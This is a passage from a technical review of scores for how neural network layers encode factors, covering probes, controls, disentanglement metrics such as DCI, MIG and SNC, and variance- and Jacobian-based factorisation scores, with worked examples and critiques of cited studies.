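Correlated factors can also inflate a score. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, generated signals in which two factors, a time lag and a gain, were strongly correlated. Classifiers trained on their model's representation identified the lag with an accuracy of 0.91 on signals with the same correlation, but 0.64 when lag and gain varied independently. The inflation was worse in speech recordings from a study of ALS, a motor neuron disease, where each participant has a single disease stage.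 When the same people appeared in the classifiers' training and test data, the classifiers predicted the stage from this representation with an accuracy of up to 0.86, because they had learned to recognise the speakers. With new people, no representation tested did better than always naming the most common stage (0.34).

Bernardi and colleagues turned this kind of test into a standard measure, cross-condition generalisation performance. Their monkeys' task had eight conditions. To score a binary variable such as context, the procedure is:

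1. Sort the conditions into the four on each side of the variable.
2. Set aside one condition from each side and fit a linear classifier on the other six.
3. Record the classifier's accuracy on the two conditions set aside.
4. Repeat for all 16 ways of choosing those two, and average.

This test uses conditions left out of training, whereas ordinary cross-validation uses new trials from the training conditions. The classifier therefore succeeds only if the variable shifts the activations in a similar way across conditions.

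Bernardi and colleagues measure that similarity directly with a parallelism score. They average the activations in each condition, pair each condition on one side with a condition on the other, and subtract the averages within each pair to get a coding vector. The score is the average cosine of the angle between coding vectors. They try every way of pairing the conditions and keep the highest score, since conditions may have no natural partners.

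For a small example, let the spot be left or right (x = −1 or 1) and low or high (y = −1 or 1), and let a layer have three units, x, y and k·x·y. A probe fitted on all four conditions can read x perfectly from the first unit, whatever k is. In the high row, a move from left to right changes the activations by (2, 0, 2k), and in the low row by (2, 0, −2k). The cosine between these vectors is

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

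At k = 0.5 the cosine is 0.6, and a classifier fitted on the high row along its coding vector still gets every low spot right if there is no noise. At k = 1 the cosine is 0 and the classifier does no better than chance. At k = 2 the cosine is −0.6 and the classifier is wrong every time. Trying every pairing would hide this last failure, because pairing left-low with right-high gives a cosine of 0. The k·x·y unit stops this code from being a sum of a column part and a row part, a condition that a later section measures.

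One of the two scores can be high while the other is low. The parallelism score uses only averages, so it can be close to 1 in a layer where individual trials are too noisy to decode.

### Readable but unused

A probe may be able to predict a factor from a layer's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. To test whether the network uses it, the experimenter has to change the activations, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

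Deleting the part of the activations that lies along a probe's weight vector can leave some of the target factor in place and disturb other factors. Suppose a layer has two units, x + y and y, where x and y are independent, centred on zero and have equal variance. The probe for x has weights (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves both units equal to y + x/2. A new probe can still predict x with an R² of 0.2, and the unit that carried only y now also carries some of x. If the network's output changes, the damage to y could be the reason.

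The error comes from confusing the direction that reads x with the direction in which x moves the activations, which is (1, 0). If the experimenter reads x with the probe and subtracts that value times (1, 0) from the activations, both units become y, which removes x and leaves the row intact. If the network still draws its spot in the right column, it doesn't need this layer's linear code for x, perhaps because the layer has another copy of x or a shortcut carries x around the layer.

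A garbled output is harder to interpret, because the edit may have removed something the network needs or produced activations that the later layers never normally receive. Swapping in a value from another picture reduces the second risk. For example, if one picture has its spot at (5, 20) and another at (12, 8), the second picture's column reading can be put into the first picture's activations. A network that uses this direction for the column and nothing else should then draw a spot at (12, 20).

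Ziogas and colleagues carried out versions of these tests on a model that splits a sound into frequency bands. The model encodes each band in its own block of dimensions, or subspace, and encodes the undivided sound in another. On simulated speech with two factors, vowel and speaker, they used three tests:

- A single-subspace test fits a linear probe to one subspace alone.
- An ablation test removes a subspace, refits the probe on the rest, and records the drop in its score.
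- A swap test takes two moments of sound that differ in one factor, exchanges one subspace, and counts how often the probe's prediction switches to the new value. It then subtracts the count for a matched control, a swap with a moment that has the same labels as the original.

The control matters because any exchange disturbs the activations, even when no factor changes.

The simulated speakers differed mainly in the highest band. Removing its subspace lowered the speaker score by 0.12 and the vowel score by 0.02, and the swaps showed the same division. To measure how specialised a subspace is, Ziogas and colleagues convert its results for the different factors into shares pf that add up to 1, and calculate

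1 + (Σ pf log pf) / log F

where F is the number of factors. They call this selectivity too, but it has nothing to do with random labels. It is 1 if the subspace affects a single factor and 0 if it affects all factors equally. The two drops above give about 0.41. As a baseline, they divided the same dimensions at random 20 times. The real subspaces were more specialised than the random ones in the prediction and ablation tests, except in the ablation test with one of the four methods for splitting the sound.

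A small drop after ablation doesn't show that a subspace lacks a factor. In this model, the subspace for the undivided sound held most of the vowel information, so the model could lose a band without losing the vowel. The model has no decoder, and the swaps changed the predictions of probes, not an output. The tests therefore show where information is, but not whether a later computation uses it.

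### When a linear probe is the wrong tool

When a linear probe scores low, the natural next step is to try a more flexible probe with its own control task. Hewitt and Liang did this for a task in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on grammatically. Their simplest probe scored 89.0 per cent and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9. When they chose each probe's settings with selectivity in mind, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8. They concluded that the simplest probe misses some information about sentence structure, but that much of the original gap came from the choice of settings.

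Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe a failure that an ordinary test set can hide. It occurs under superposition, when a layer carries more variables than it has dimensions, which can work if only a few are active at a time. Take three variables between 0 and 1, at most two of them active, and a layer with two units:

h₁ = z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2,  h₂ = (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃)

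Each variable moves the activations in its own direction, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. The label to predict is whether z₁ is above 0.5.

Suppose the fitting data pair z₁ with z₂, and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. The linear rule h₁ + h₂/√3 > 0.5 then always classifies correctly whether z₁ is above 0.5, because its left side equals z₁ − z₃ and z₃ is zero whenever z₁ is active. If z₁ and z₃ do occur together and both are uniform, the rule misses three-quarters of the cases where z₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy is 62.5 per cent. Fitting on all three pairs wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the correct boundary is bent. The layer has still lost no information about z₁, since max(0, h₁ + |h₂|/√3) returns it exactly.

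Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrated the problem with the same withheld pair, then scaled it up to 10,000 variables mixed at random into fewer dimensions. The first variable appeared only with variables from the first half of the list in training, and only with variables from the second half in the test. They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which looks for a small set of active variables for each input whose directions add up to the observed activations. A classifier then predicted the label from the variables that sparse coding recovered.

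When sparse coding was given the true directions, its accuracy on the unseen combinations was about 0.97 at every problem size. When it had to learn the directions, it scored 0.92 in problems of up to 500 variables, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. In a separate experiment with 100 variables in 47 dimensions, sparse coding scored 0.88 and the probe 0.68. With thousands of variables, sparse coding failed to learn the right directions and scored lower than the probe. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding such directions in language models, had no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations at any size.

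Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes outperform sparse autoencoders, including on shifted data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that this shows a weakness of the autoencoders and doesn't show that linear decoding is sufficient. They call a variable linearly represented if it adds its own direction to the activations, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activations recovers it. A probe tests only whether a variable is linearly accessible. They estimate that with a million variables, 100 of them active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because they come from growth rates with the unknown constants set to 1.

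The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On text classification, sparse coding scored only slightly higher than a linear probe, with 92.38 per cent against 92.21 on Pythia-70M and 95.79 against 95.62 on Gemma-2-2B. The test texts contained no withheld combinations, because no public benchmark for natural language has them. The failure on unseen combinations has so far been shown only on synthetic data. It is also unlikely to explain a low score in a layer that has hundreds of units and carries only a spot's x and y, since such a layer has plenty of room for both.

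### A minimum set of controls

For a layer-by-layer study of a few known factors, these controls are a reasonable minimum:

- **Untrained copies.** Probe about five randomly initialised networks at every layer and plot their range behind the trained curve.
- **Scrambled factor values.** Refit this control at every layer with the real probe's penalty. If its score changes with depth, the layers differ in how easily a probe can memorise from them, and small differences in the main curve mean little.
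- **A withheld block.** Report the error on a random split and on withheld combinations, in the factor's own units. If the network's training data also left out a block, fit the probe on combinations the network saw and test it on those it didn't.
- **A small nonlinear probe.** Where the linear curve falls, this can show whether the factor has gone or only changed format. It needs its own scrambled control.
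- **An edit to the activations.** Any claim that the network uses a factor at some layer needs a swap there, a matched control swap, and a measurement of the network's actual output. A study that claims only that the factor is readable can leave this out.

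## Scores from single units and from subspaces of variance

A linear probe can reach an R² of 1 for two factors whose directions are only three degrees apart, so R² does not show how well a layer separates them. Factorisation scores measure that separation. Many of them come from research on autoencoders, networks that pass each input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, and are highest when each factor has its own unit. Lindsey and Issa designed a score that requires only that the factors have separate directions, which suits the hidden layers of ordinary networks better.

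### One factor per unit

Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) restates and extends them. The experimenter trains a probe to predict K factors from a layer's L units, then measures how much each unit contributes to each prediction. With a linear probe, the size of a unit's weight can serve as its importance. Dividing each importance by the total for its factor gives a table R, in which Rᵢⱼ is unit i's share of the importance for factor j and every column sums to 1.

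Disentanglement (D) is high when each unit matters for only one factor. For unit i, let Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, which is the share of the unit's importance that goes to factor j. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A unit's score is 1 if the unit is important for only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all K. The overall score D is the average of these scores weighted by each unit's total importance, so unused units do not affect it.

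Completeness (C) is high when each factor needs only one unit:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

and the overall C is the plain average over factors. Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. If the factors have a variance of 1 and the error is squared error, I is the same as the probe's R².

D and C can differ. Suppose a layer has three units, two of which carry noisy copies of the spot's column while the third carries its row, and the probe relies equally on the two copies. The probe uses each unit to predict only one factor, so D is 1. But it uses two units to predict the column, so the column's completeness is 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37. The row's completeness is 1, so C, the average over both factors, is 0.68.

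The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't need a probe. For each factor zⱼ, the experimenter finds the unit with the most information about it, h₍₁₎, and the runner-up, h₍₂₎, and calculates

MIGⱼ = [MI(h₍₁₎; zⱼ) − MI(h₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ)

where MI is mutual information and H(zⱼ) is the factor's entropy, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The final score is the average over factors. A similar score called SAP uses each unit's R² for the factor in place of mutual information.

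All of these scores depend on how the code lines up with the units. If one of a layer's two units carries x and the other carries y, D, C and MIG are all 1. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, as in the first section, a probe for either coordinate gives both units weights of equal size, so every entry of R is ½ and D and C fall to 0. Both units are also equally informative about x, so MIG is 0. Even a rotation of 10 degrees lowers D and C to 0.39.

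The same rotation leaves every linear probe's R² unchanged. If Q is the rotation and w the old weights, the weights Qw give the same prediction, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Qw also has the same length as w, so R² stays the same for probes fitted with a ridge penalty, unless the experimenter standardises the units again after rotating them.

Eastwood and colleagues tested a similar case on MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven labelled factors. They mixed the true factor values so that each of seven units carried nearly the same amount of every factor. In theory D and C should be 0, but with a small neural network as the probe the scores were 0.13 and 0.22. Informativeness was 1.0, and even a probe with no hidden layers predicted the factors almost perfectly.

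Such a low score matters for a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose extra training penalty is meant to give each factor its own unit. But in a hidden layer of an ordinary network, the next layer's weights can undo a rotation, and a drop in D doesn't show whether the layer has mixed the factors or only rotated them.

Completeness scores also aren't directly comparable between layers of different widths, because the base of the logarithm is the number of units. A factor spread evenly over ten units scores 0.5 in a layer of 100 units and 0.67 in a layer of 1,000. The wider layer scores higher only because it has more units that don't encode the factor.

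The score also depends on the choice of probe. On the raw pixels of MPI3D-Real, Eastwood and colleagues measured a D of 0.22 with the small neural network and 0.84 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. By the random forest's score, the raw photographs were much more disentangled than a β-VAE's representation, which scored 0.39.

### Entanglement that the unit scores miss

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, show that these scores can also mislead when the researcher wants unit alignment. In their example, a model with two units encodes a dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles. The first unit predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy, and the second is pure noise. The gap between the two units is then 0.19 bits for each factor, so MIG is 0.19.

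Now suppose the second unit learns to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy. Mahon and colleagues argue that this model is closer to being disentangled, because the first unit now only has to lose its information about shape. But the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07, so MIG falls to 0.13. SAP and the average of D and C also fall. All three scores fall because they match each factor to its best unit separately, and so can match colour and shape to the same unit. This is a flaw in a score meant to track progress towards one factor per unit, but it is less clearly a flaw in completeness, because the second model does spread shape over more units.

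Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors to units at once, giving each factor a different unit and choosing the assignment with the largest total mutual information. Their single-neuron classification score (SNC) measures how accurately each matched unit alone predicts its factor, rescaled so that chance is 0. In the example, the SNC rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

Several units can also jointly encode a factor that none of them encodes alone. Suppose one unit encodes whether the spot is on the left or right, and two other units each carry a random bit, with the bits equal when the spot is on the left and different when it is on the right. The two bits together determine the side, though either bit alone gives no information about it. MIG compares units one at a time, so it misses this second copy. To detect such copies, Mahon and colleagues' neuron knockout score removes the matched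 unit and trains a small neural network on all the others. The score is the drop in accuracy from that of a network trained on every unit, and a large drop is good.

Mahon and colleagues applied both scores to several autoencoders designed to disentangle. For a β-VAE trained on 3dshapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the matched single units scored only 19.9 per cent on average, while a small neural network reading all the units was 99.8 per cent accurate. Removing the matched unit lowered that network's accuracy by only 8.0 points. The researchers treat this as evidence of distributed entanglement, but also point out that the redundancy is useful, because a factor held entirely in one unit is lost if that unit is lost.

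They then checked which scores predicted compositional generalisation. They withheld one combination of size and shape, trained an autoencoder on the rest, and trained a classifier to identify size and shape from the autoencoder's code. Most models performed near chance on the withheld combinations, and the best identified both properties about 30 per cent of the time after correction for chance. Across six models and three datasets, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with SNC, 0.72 with neuron knockout, 0.57 with MIG and 0.46 with D.

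This contradicts the earlier finding by Montero and colleagues that combining factors in new ways is largely unrelated to disentanglement. Mahon and colleagues attribute the difference to Montero's method, which judged a decoder's images rather than the code itself. But Mahon and colleagues' own evidence is weak, because two of the three datasets gave results close to chance for every model, so most of the variation comes from the six models on 3dshapes. On that dataset alone, the correlations for SNC, completeness and MIG were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80, and these differences are too small to distinguish with only six models.

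SNC also handles rotations no better than DCI does. Mahon and colleagues deliberately require each factor to lie along a unit's axis, so their corrections help with autoencoders but not with hidden layers.

### How flexible the probe has to be

Eastwood and colleagues extend DCI with a score that tolerates rotation. They train probes of increasing capacity, from a linear probe to large neural networks, and plot test error against capacity. The curve is flat if a linear probe already gets the best possible result from the layer. For a layer like the one made of x·y and y, the curve starts high and falls, because only a more flexible probe can recover x.

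Explicitness (E) summarises this curve. Let A be the area between the curve and its own lowest point, counted up to the capacity at which the curve reaches that point. Then

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)]

where κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error from guessing the mean, and ℓ* is the best error possible. If the linear probe does as well as any other, E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows, E is 0, and if most of the fall comes late, E is negative.

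Explicitness (E) cannot be interpreted without informativeness (I). A layer that has lost x completely also has an E of 1, because no probe does better than guessing and the curve is flat. Eastwood and colleagues define the two scores to be read together. I measures how much information the best probe can extract, and E measures how easily a simpler probe can extract it.

E also depends on the kind of probe and the number of units. For the mixed factor values, E was 1.0 with neural networks but 0.72 with random forests. The trees in a random forest split the data on one unit at a time, so they need many splits to follow a direction that combines several units. Among autoencoders trained on MPI3D-Real, E rose from 0.74 with 5 units to 0.93 with 500, partly because a linear probe on a wider layer has more weights. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also report the size of each representation,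 as the ratio of factors to units.

Across 30 representations, E had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of new linear probes on 14 further tasks, while D and C had much weaker correlations. Seven of the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors, and the other seven were to say whether a factor was above its median. A layer from which a linear probe can easily read the factors will naturally do well on such tasks, which makes E's high correlation less impressive.

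Eastwood and colleagues prove that if I and E are both 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the representation matches the true factors up to an invertible linear transformation. This transformation can be a rotation, but it can also make the directions for two factors almost coincide. Explicitness, like a linear probe, therefore does not measure how well separated the factors' directions are.

### Variance outside the other factors' directions

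Lindsey and Issa measure the overlap between directions without reference to the units. Their score for one factor in one layer takes six steps:

1. Choose a set of base images, and make several versions of each in which only the chosen factor changes.
2. For each base image, compute the variance of every unit's activation across the versions and add up the units. The average over base images is the factor's variance, V.
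3. For each base image, average the activations over its versions. This removes the chosen factor, so the averages differ only because of the other factors.
4. Run a principal components analysis on these averages, and keep the top components that together hold 90 per cent of their variance. These components span the other factors' subspace.
5. Project the original activations onto that subspace and repeat step 2, which gives V_in, the part of the factor's variance that lies inside it.
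6. Compute

factorisation = 1 − V_in / V

A score of 1 means that the factor changes the activations only along directions that the other factors don't affect, and a score of 0 means that all of its effect lies within the subspace that the other factors affect.

If a layer represents x along one direction and y along another, and adds the two, the score is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. The rotated pair scores 1 because its directions are still perpendicular. The layer with units x + y and x + 0.9y scores 0.003 because its directions are only three degrees apart.

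Lindsey and Issa measure invariance separately:

invariance = 1 − V / V_all

where V_all is the variance across all the images. If two units carry x and y with equal variance, the invariance to each factor is 0.5. Shrinking the first unit's activations to a tenth of their size raises the invariance to x to 0.99 and leaves its factorisation at 1. Invariance is relative, though. Making the second unit's activations ten times larger also raises the invariance to x to 0.99, although nothing about the coding of x has changed. And if a layer discards x completely, V is 0 and the factorisation score is undefined.

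The second version of the score avoids choosing a number of components. It uses the covariance matrices that describe how the units vary together, A when the chosen factor changes and B when the others do:

factorisation = 1 − tr(AᵀB) / √[tr(AᵀA) tr(BᵀB)]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The fraction is 0 if the two sets of changes lie in perpendicular subspaces, and 1 if the matrices are identical apart from scale.

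For two one-dimensional factors, this version also gives 1 − cos²θ, but the two versions differ when factors use several directions. Suppose the background moves the activations equally along four perpendicular directions, and the lighting moves them along only one of the four. The component-based score is 0 for lighting, because all of its variance lies in the background's subspace, and 0.75 for background, because only a quarter of its variance lies along the lighting direction. The covariance version treats the factors symmetrically and gives 0.5 for both, so it can't show which factor's variance lies within the other's subspace.

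### From V4 to IT

Lindsey and Issa first applied the score to the recordings from V4 and from IT, which comes later in the visual pathway. The monkeys saw 64 objects in varying poses and positions on varying backgrounds. In both areas, the factorisation of object identity from the other properties was higher than in a control with shuffled identity labels, and it was higher in IT than in V4. Invariance also rose from V4 to IT. It rose more when Lindsey and Issa measured it only within the directions that hold 90 per cent of the variance due to identity, as one would expect if variance due to pose and background had moved out of those directions.

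The rotation experiment described in the first section tested whether factorisation helps a decoder. For each object class c, write a_c for the average response. The altered response is

a′ = W a_c + (a − a_c)

where the matrix W turns the direction along which the class averages differ most into the direction along which responses vary most within a class, then does the same for the second direction of each kind, and so on. The differences between responses to the same object stay exactly as they were.

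A layer with two units shows why this makes classification less accurate. Suppose two classes have averages of −1 and 1 on the first unit, while responses within each class vary only on the second, with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier can use the first unit and make no mistakes. After the rotation, the averages are at −1 and 1 on the second unit, where the variation within each class largely hides the difference between them. If that variation is normally distributed, the best classifier is right only 63 per cent of the time. The rotation doesn't change the variance between classes, the variance within them or the invariance, but it lowers factorisation from 1 to 0.

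The loss of decoding accuracy in the monkey data shows that the measured level of invariance does not by itself explain how well a decoder can identify the object. But the rotation is extreme. Lindsey and Issa compare it to flattening a square until all its corners lie on a line, so it doesn't show how much the smaller difference in factorisation between V4 and IT matters for decoding.

### Networks compared with brains

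With artificial networks, Lindsey and Issa could vary each property separately. They took 100 base scenes, each an object pasted onto a natural background, and made ten versions of each scene for each of four factors, or 4,000 images in all:

- **Background:** ten randomly chosen backgrounds.
- **Object pose:** rotations of up to 90 degrees either way about all three axes, along with changes in position and size.
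- **Camera viewpoint:** crops covering between 20 and 100 per cent of the image.
- **Lighting:** random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

The last two are approximations, since a crop doesn't reveal a new side of an object and a colour shift doesn't move its shadows. They also follow the standard image changes used to train some of the networks in the study, such as SimCLR and MoCo. These networks are trained to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture, so their scores for viewpoint and lighting partly reflect that training objective.

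The networks included image classifiers and networks trained without labels, and most used the ResNet-50 architecture. In their final layers, trained networks had higher factorisation of all four factors than an untrained ResNet-50. Training typically raised invariance to background and lighting and lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. Trained networks therefore tended to respond more strongly to an object's pose, relative to other changes, while keeping pose better separated from those changes. However, the baseline was a single untrained network, and its architecture differed from that of some trained networks.

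Lindsey and Issa then asked whether the networks with higher scores were also more like brains. They used 12 datasets, six from macaques and six from humans. For each species, two covered V4, two covered higher visual areas, and two recorded behaviour in object recognition. To compare a network with neural data, they reduced its activations to 300 principal components and used ridge regression to predict the response of each neuron, or of each small volume of tissue in a human brain scan. They calculated the rank correlation, across networks, between a factorisation score and prediction accuracy.

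Networks with higher factorisation generally predicted the brain and behavioural data better, and this held for all four factors. Invariance to background and lighting also went with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint had correlations that were zero or negative. The pattern for factorisation survived several changes of method:

- using only the ResNet-50 networks;
- using the covariance version of the score;
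- replacing the made-up scenes with natural videos, in which frames 200 milliseconds apart stood in for small changes of pose or viewpoint.

Object classification accuracy was already known to predict how brain-like a network is, but the relationship weakens among the most accurate networks. Lindsey and Issa fitted a regression on 80 per cent of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. Factorisation and classification accuracy together predicted a network's match to the data significantly better than classification accuracy alone.

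None of these results is a curve over depth. The comparison with the untrained network uses the last representational layer, and the summary correlations average each network's scores over its last five. Lindsey and Issa averaged the layers so that the results wouldn't depend on one layer's peculiarities, such as whether it pools or convolves. In a network as deep as ResNet-50, the last five layers leave out most of the processing, and the average could be the same whether scores rose or fell across those five. The score can be computed at any layer, but the study doesn't show whether factorisation grows steadily through a network or appears only near the end. The comparison of V4 with IT is closer to a depth curve, but it has only two points.

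### Objections and replies

In the reviews that *eLife* published with Lindsey and Issa's paper, one reviewer suggested that the correlation with brain data might be due to the networks' dimensionality, because other researchers had found that networks with higher-dimensional representations predict the visual cortex better. Dimensionality affects the score directly. If the other factors fill k dimensions of a D-dimensional space and the chosen factor moves the activations in a random direction, the score is 1 − k/D on average. With k = 20, the average score is 0.8 for a layer with D = 100 and 0.98 for one with D = 1,000, although neither layer has learned to separate anything.

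Lindsey and Issa replied with a new analysis using the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality that estimates how many directions the activations' variance is spread over. On average, factorisation predicted a network's match to the data better than this ratio did. For brain data, adding factorisation to classification accuracy improved the prediction significantly more than adding dimensionality. They accept that dimensionality may account for some of factorisation's predictive power, and they regard high dimensionality as one way for a network to achieve factorisation. This is a reasonable answer when comparing networks, but it doesn't make scores from layers of different widths comparable, so a plot of the score against depth needs the same untrained baseline as a probe curve.

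The first version of the paper always used the top ten principal components for the other factors' subspace, and one of Lindsey and Issa's reviewers also called this number arbitrary. The reviewer suggested averaging a normalised cross product of the activation changes caused by two factors, an idea close to the Jacobian-based score. The published version uses the 90 per cent threshold and adds the covariance score, which needs no threshold. Lindsey (2024), a preprint version of the same paper, also describes the threshold as "somewhat arbitrary", but reports that the main results change little between 50 and 99 per cent.

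This stability was found in those networks and images and may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the other factors are a spot's row and brightness. The row accounts for 91 per cent of the variance due to these factors, all of it on one unit, and brightness accounts for the remaining 9 per cent on a second unit. If the spot's column changes only the second unit, the column's score is 1 with a threshold of 90 per cent, because the subspace includes only the first unit. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the subspace includes both units and the score is 0. The experimenter should therefore report the score at several thresholds.

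A reviewer also asked whether perpendicular subspaces guarantee that a factor has the same effect in every class, so that turning a cup and turning a car would shift the activations in parallel. Lindsey and Issa replied that the score doesn't require this. Responses to different factors only have to occupy different dimensions, and can be arranged in any way within those dimensions.

This makes the score more permissive than the parallelism score and the previous section's other tests of generalisation. Take the layer with units x, y and k·x·y, where x and y are each −1 or 1. After averaging over x, only the y unit still varies, and changing x never affects it, so the factorisation score for x is 1 whatever k is. Yet at k = 2, a classifier for x fitted only on the points where y = 1 fails on every point where y = −1.

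The raw picture of a one-pixel spot also gets a perfect score. Averaging over all the columns turns each row of the picture into a uniform faint line, and moving the spot along its row doesn't change any row's total brightness. Horizontal movement therefore produces no variance in the subspace that those lines span. But the previous section showed that a probe fitted without the central block could not locate a spot there, so a factorisation score of 1 does not guarantee that a readout will work on unseen combinations.

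Reviewers also questioned the link to the brain. The regression that predicts neural responses can stretch and tilt a network's directions, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether the brain's own directions are perpendicular. In response, Lindsey and Issa expanded a second comparison, which checks whether pairs of images that produce similar activations in the network also produce similar responses in the brain. This comparison is sensitive to angles, and it gave comparable results. According to the journal's first assessment, showing factorisation in neural responses would need more evidence. The final assessment calls the evidence "convincing", but only for the correlation between factorisation and how well networks predict neural data.

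Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that the evidence from networks is correlational. They suggest training networks to increase factorisation directly and checking whether this makes the networks more brain-like, but leave that experiment to future work.

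## The score from local directions of change

The variance-based scores pool activations over many inputs before comparing directions. An experimenter who can vary the factors continuously can also compare directions at a single input. Liang and colleagues designed such a score for their spot-drawing network, whose inputs encode the coordinates x and y. At each spot position, the score compares the directions in which a layer's activations move after a small change in x and after a small change in y.

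### Two tangent vectors

Moving the spot a small distance ε to the right changes a layer's D activations, α(x, y), by about ε times the vector t_x, and moving it down by ε changes them by about ε times t_y, where

t_x = ∂α/∂x,  t_y = ∂α/∂y

These tangent vectors have one entry per unit. Side by side, they form the Jacobian J, a table with D rows and two columns. The matrix g = JᵀJ contains their inner products:

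g_xx = t_x · t_x,  g_yy = t_y · t_y,  g_xy = t_x · t_y

The first two entries are the squared lengths of the tangents, so they measure how sensitive the layer is to each coordinate. The third is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and it is 0 when the tangents are perpendicular. Liang and colleagues adopted g from work by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2023) on how networks magnify the areas near decision boundaries. Their score at one position is

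factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

and the layer's score is the average over a grid of positions. For the rotated pair of units from the first section, the tangents are perpendicular and the score is 1. For the units x + y and x + 0.9y, g_xx is 2, g_yy is 1.81 and g_xy is 1.9, so the score is 0.501.

With more than two factors, g has a row and a column for each. Liang and colleagues suggest inspecting the off-diagonal entries in that case but don't define a single score.

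### Computing the tangents

Software for training neural networks can calculate the derivatives exactly. Forward-mode automatic differentiation carries a derivative through the network alongside the activations, so one pass per factor gives that factor's tangent at every layer. Reverse mode, which ordinary training uses, would need a separate pass for each unit. The calculation has to start from x itself. In one version of Liang and colleagues' network, x is the centre of a smooth bump of activity across 28 input units, so the calculation must include the step that converts x into those 28 values.

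The experimenter can also estimate a tangent by running the network at two nearby positions:

t_x ≈ [α(x + ε, y) − α(x − ε, y)] / 2ε

Rounding errors dominate the estimate if ε is too small, but if ε is too large, the two positions may lie on opposite sides of a point where a ReLU switches on, and the estimate then mixes two slopes.

An estimate that steps in only one direction can make factors look entangled when they aren't. In the raw picture of a one-pixel spot, moving the spot one column to the right turns off the current pixel and turns on the one beside it. Moving it one row down turns off the same pixel and turns on the one below. Because the two changes share a pixel, g_xy is 1 while g_xx and g_yy are both 2, and the score is 0.75. The two-sided estimate compares the pixels on either side of the current one, so the horizontal and vertical changes share no pixels and the score is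 1.

### Why the lowest score is 0.5

Let θ be the angle between the tangents and r the ratio of their lengths. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the product of the lengths gives

factorisation = 1 − |cos θ| / (r + 1/r)

The sum r + 1/r is never less than 2, so the score is never less than 0.5. The same limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which |g_xy| is at most √(g_xx g_yy), because this geometric mean is at most half of g_xx + g_yy. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the layer moves in the same direction for both coordinates, or in exactly opposite directions, with equal sensitivity. Anyone who assumes that the scale starts at 0 would mistake this score for half separation.

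The table compares the score with two alternatives, the absolute-cosine score, 1 − |cos θ|, and the squared-cosine score, 1 − cos²θ. Both variance-based scores equal the squared-cosine score when a layer adds x along one direction and y along another.

| Angle | Tangent lengths | Jacobian-based score | Absolute-cosine score | Squared-cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
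| 45° | 1 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0° | 1 and 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 and 10 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The fourth row shows the main weakness of the Jacobian-based score. The tangents are parallel, but the score is 0.90 because the layer is ten times as sensitive to one coordinate as to the other. Mismatched units have the same effect. If an experimenter records x in pixels but y as a fraction of a 28-pixel picture's height, t_y becomes 28 times longer, and parallel tangents of otherwise equal length score 0.96. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring both coordinates in the same units. But a layer can still respond more strongly to one coordinate, and the score can rise from one layer to the next because this imbalance grows, even if the angle between the tangents stays the same.

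If a layer has lost x completely, t_x is zero, so g_xy is 0 and the score is 1. The formula therefore gives the same score to a layer that is invariant to one factor as to a layer that factorises both perfectly.

Dividing by the product of the lengths solves the problem of scale:

1 − |g_xy| / √(g_xx g_yy) = 1 − |cos θ|

This version runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling either factor doesn't change it. It is undefined wherever a tangent is zero, so the experimenter should report how many grid positions this affects. Where a tangent is very short but not zero, the angle may depend mostly on rounding errors.

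### Volume

Liang and colleagues also calculate a volume measure, the square root of the determinant of g:

√det g = √(g_xx g_yy − g_xy²) = ‖t_x‖ ‖t_y‖ sin θ

The area of the parallelogram that the two tangents span measures how much the layer stretches or shrinks a small patch of spot positions. Liang and colleagues plot the logarithm of this area across the whole picture for each layer, which can reveal distortion in one region that an average would hide.

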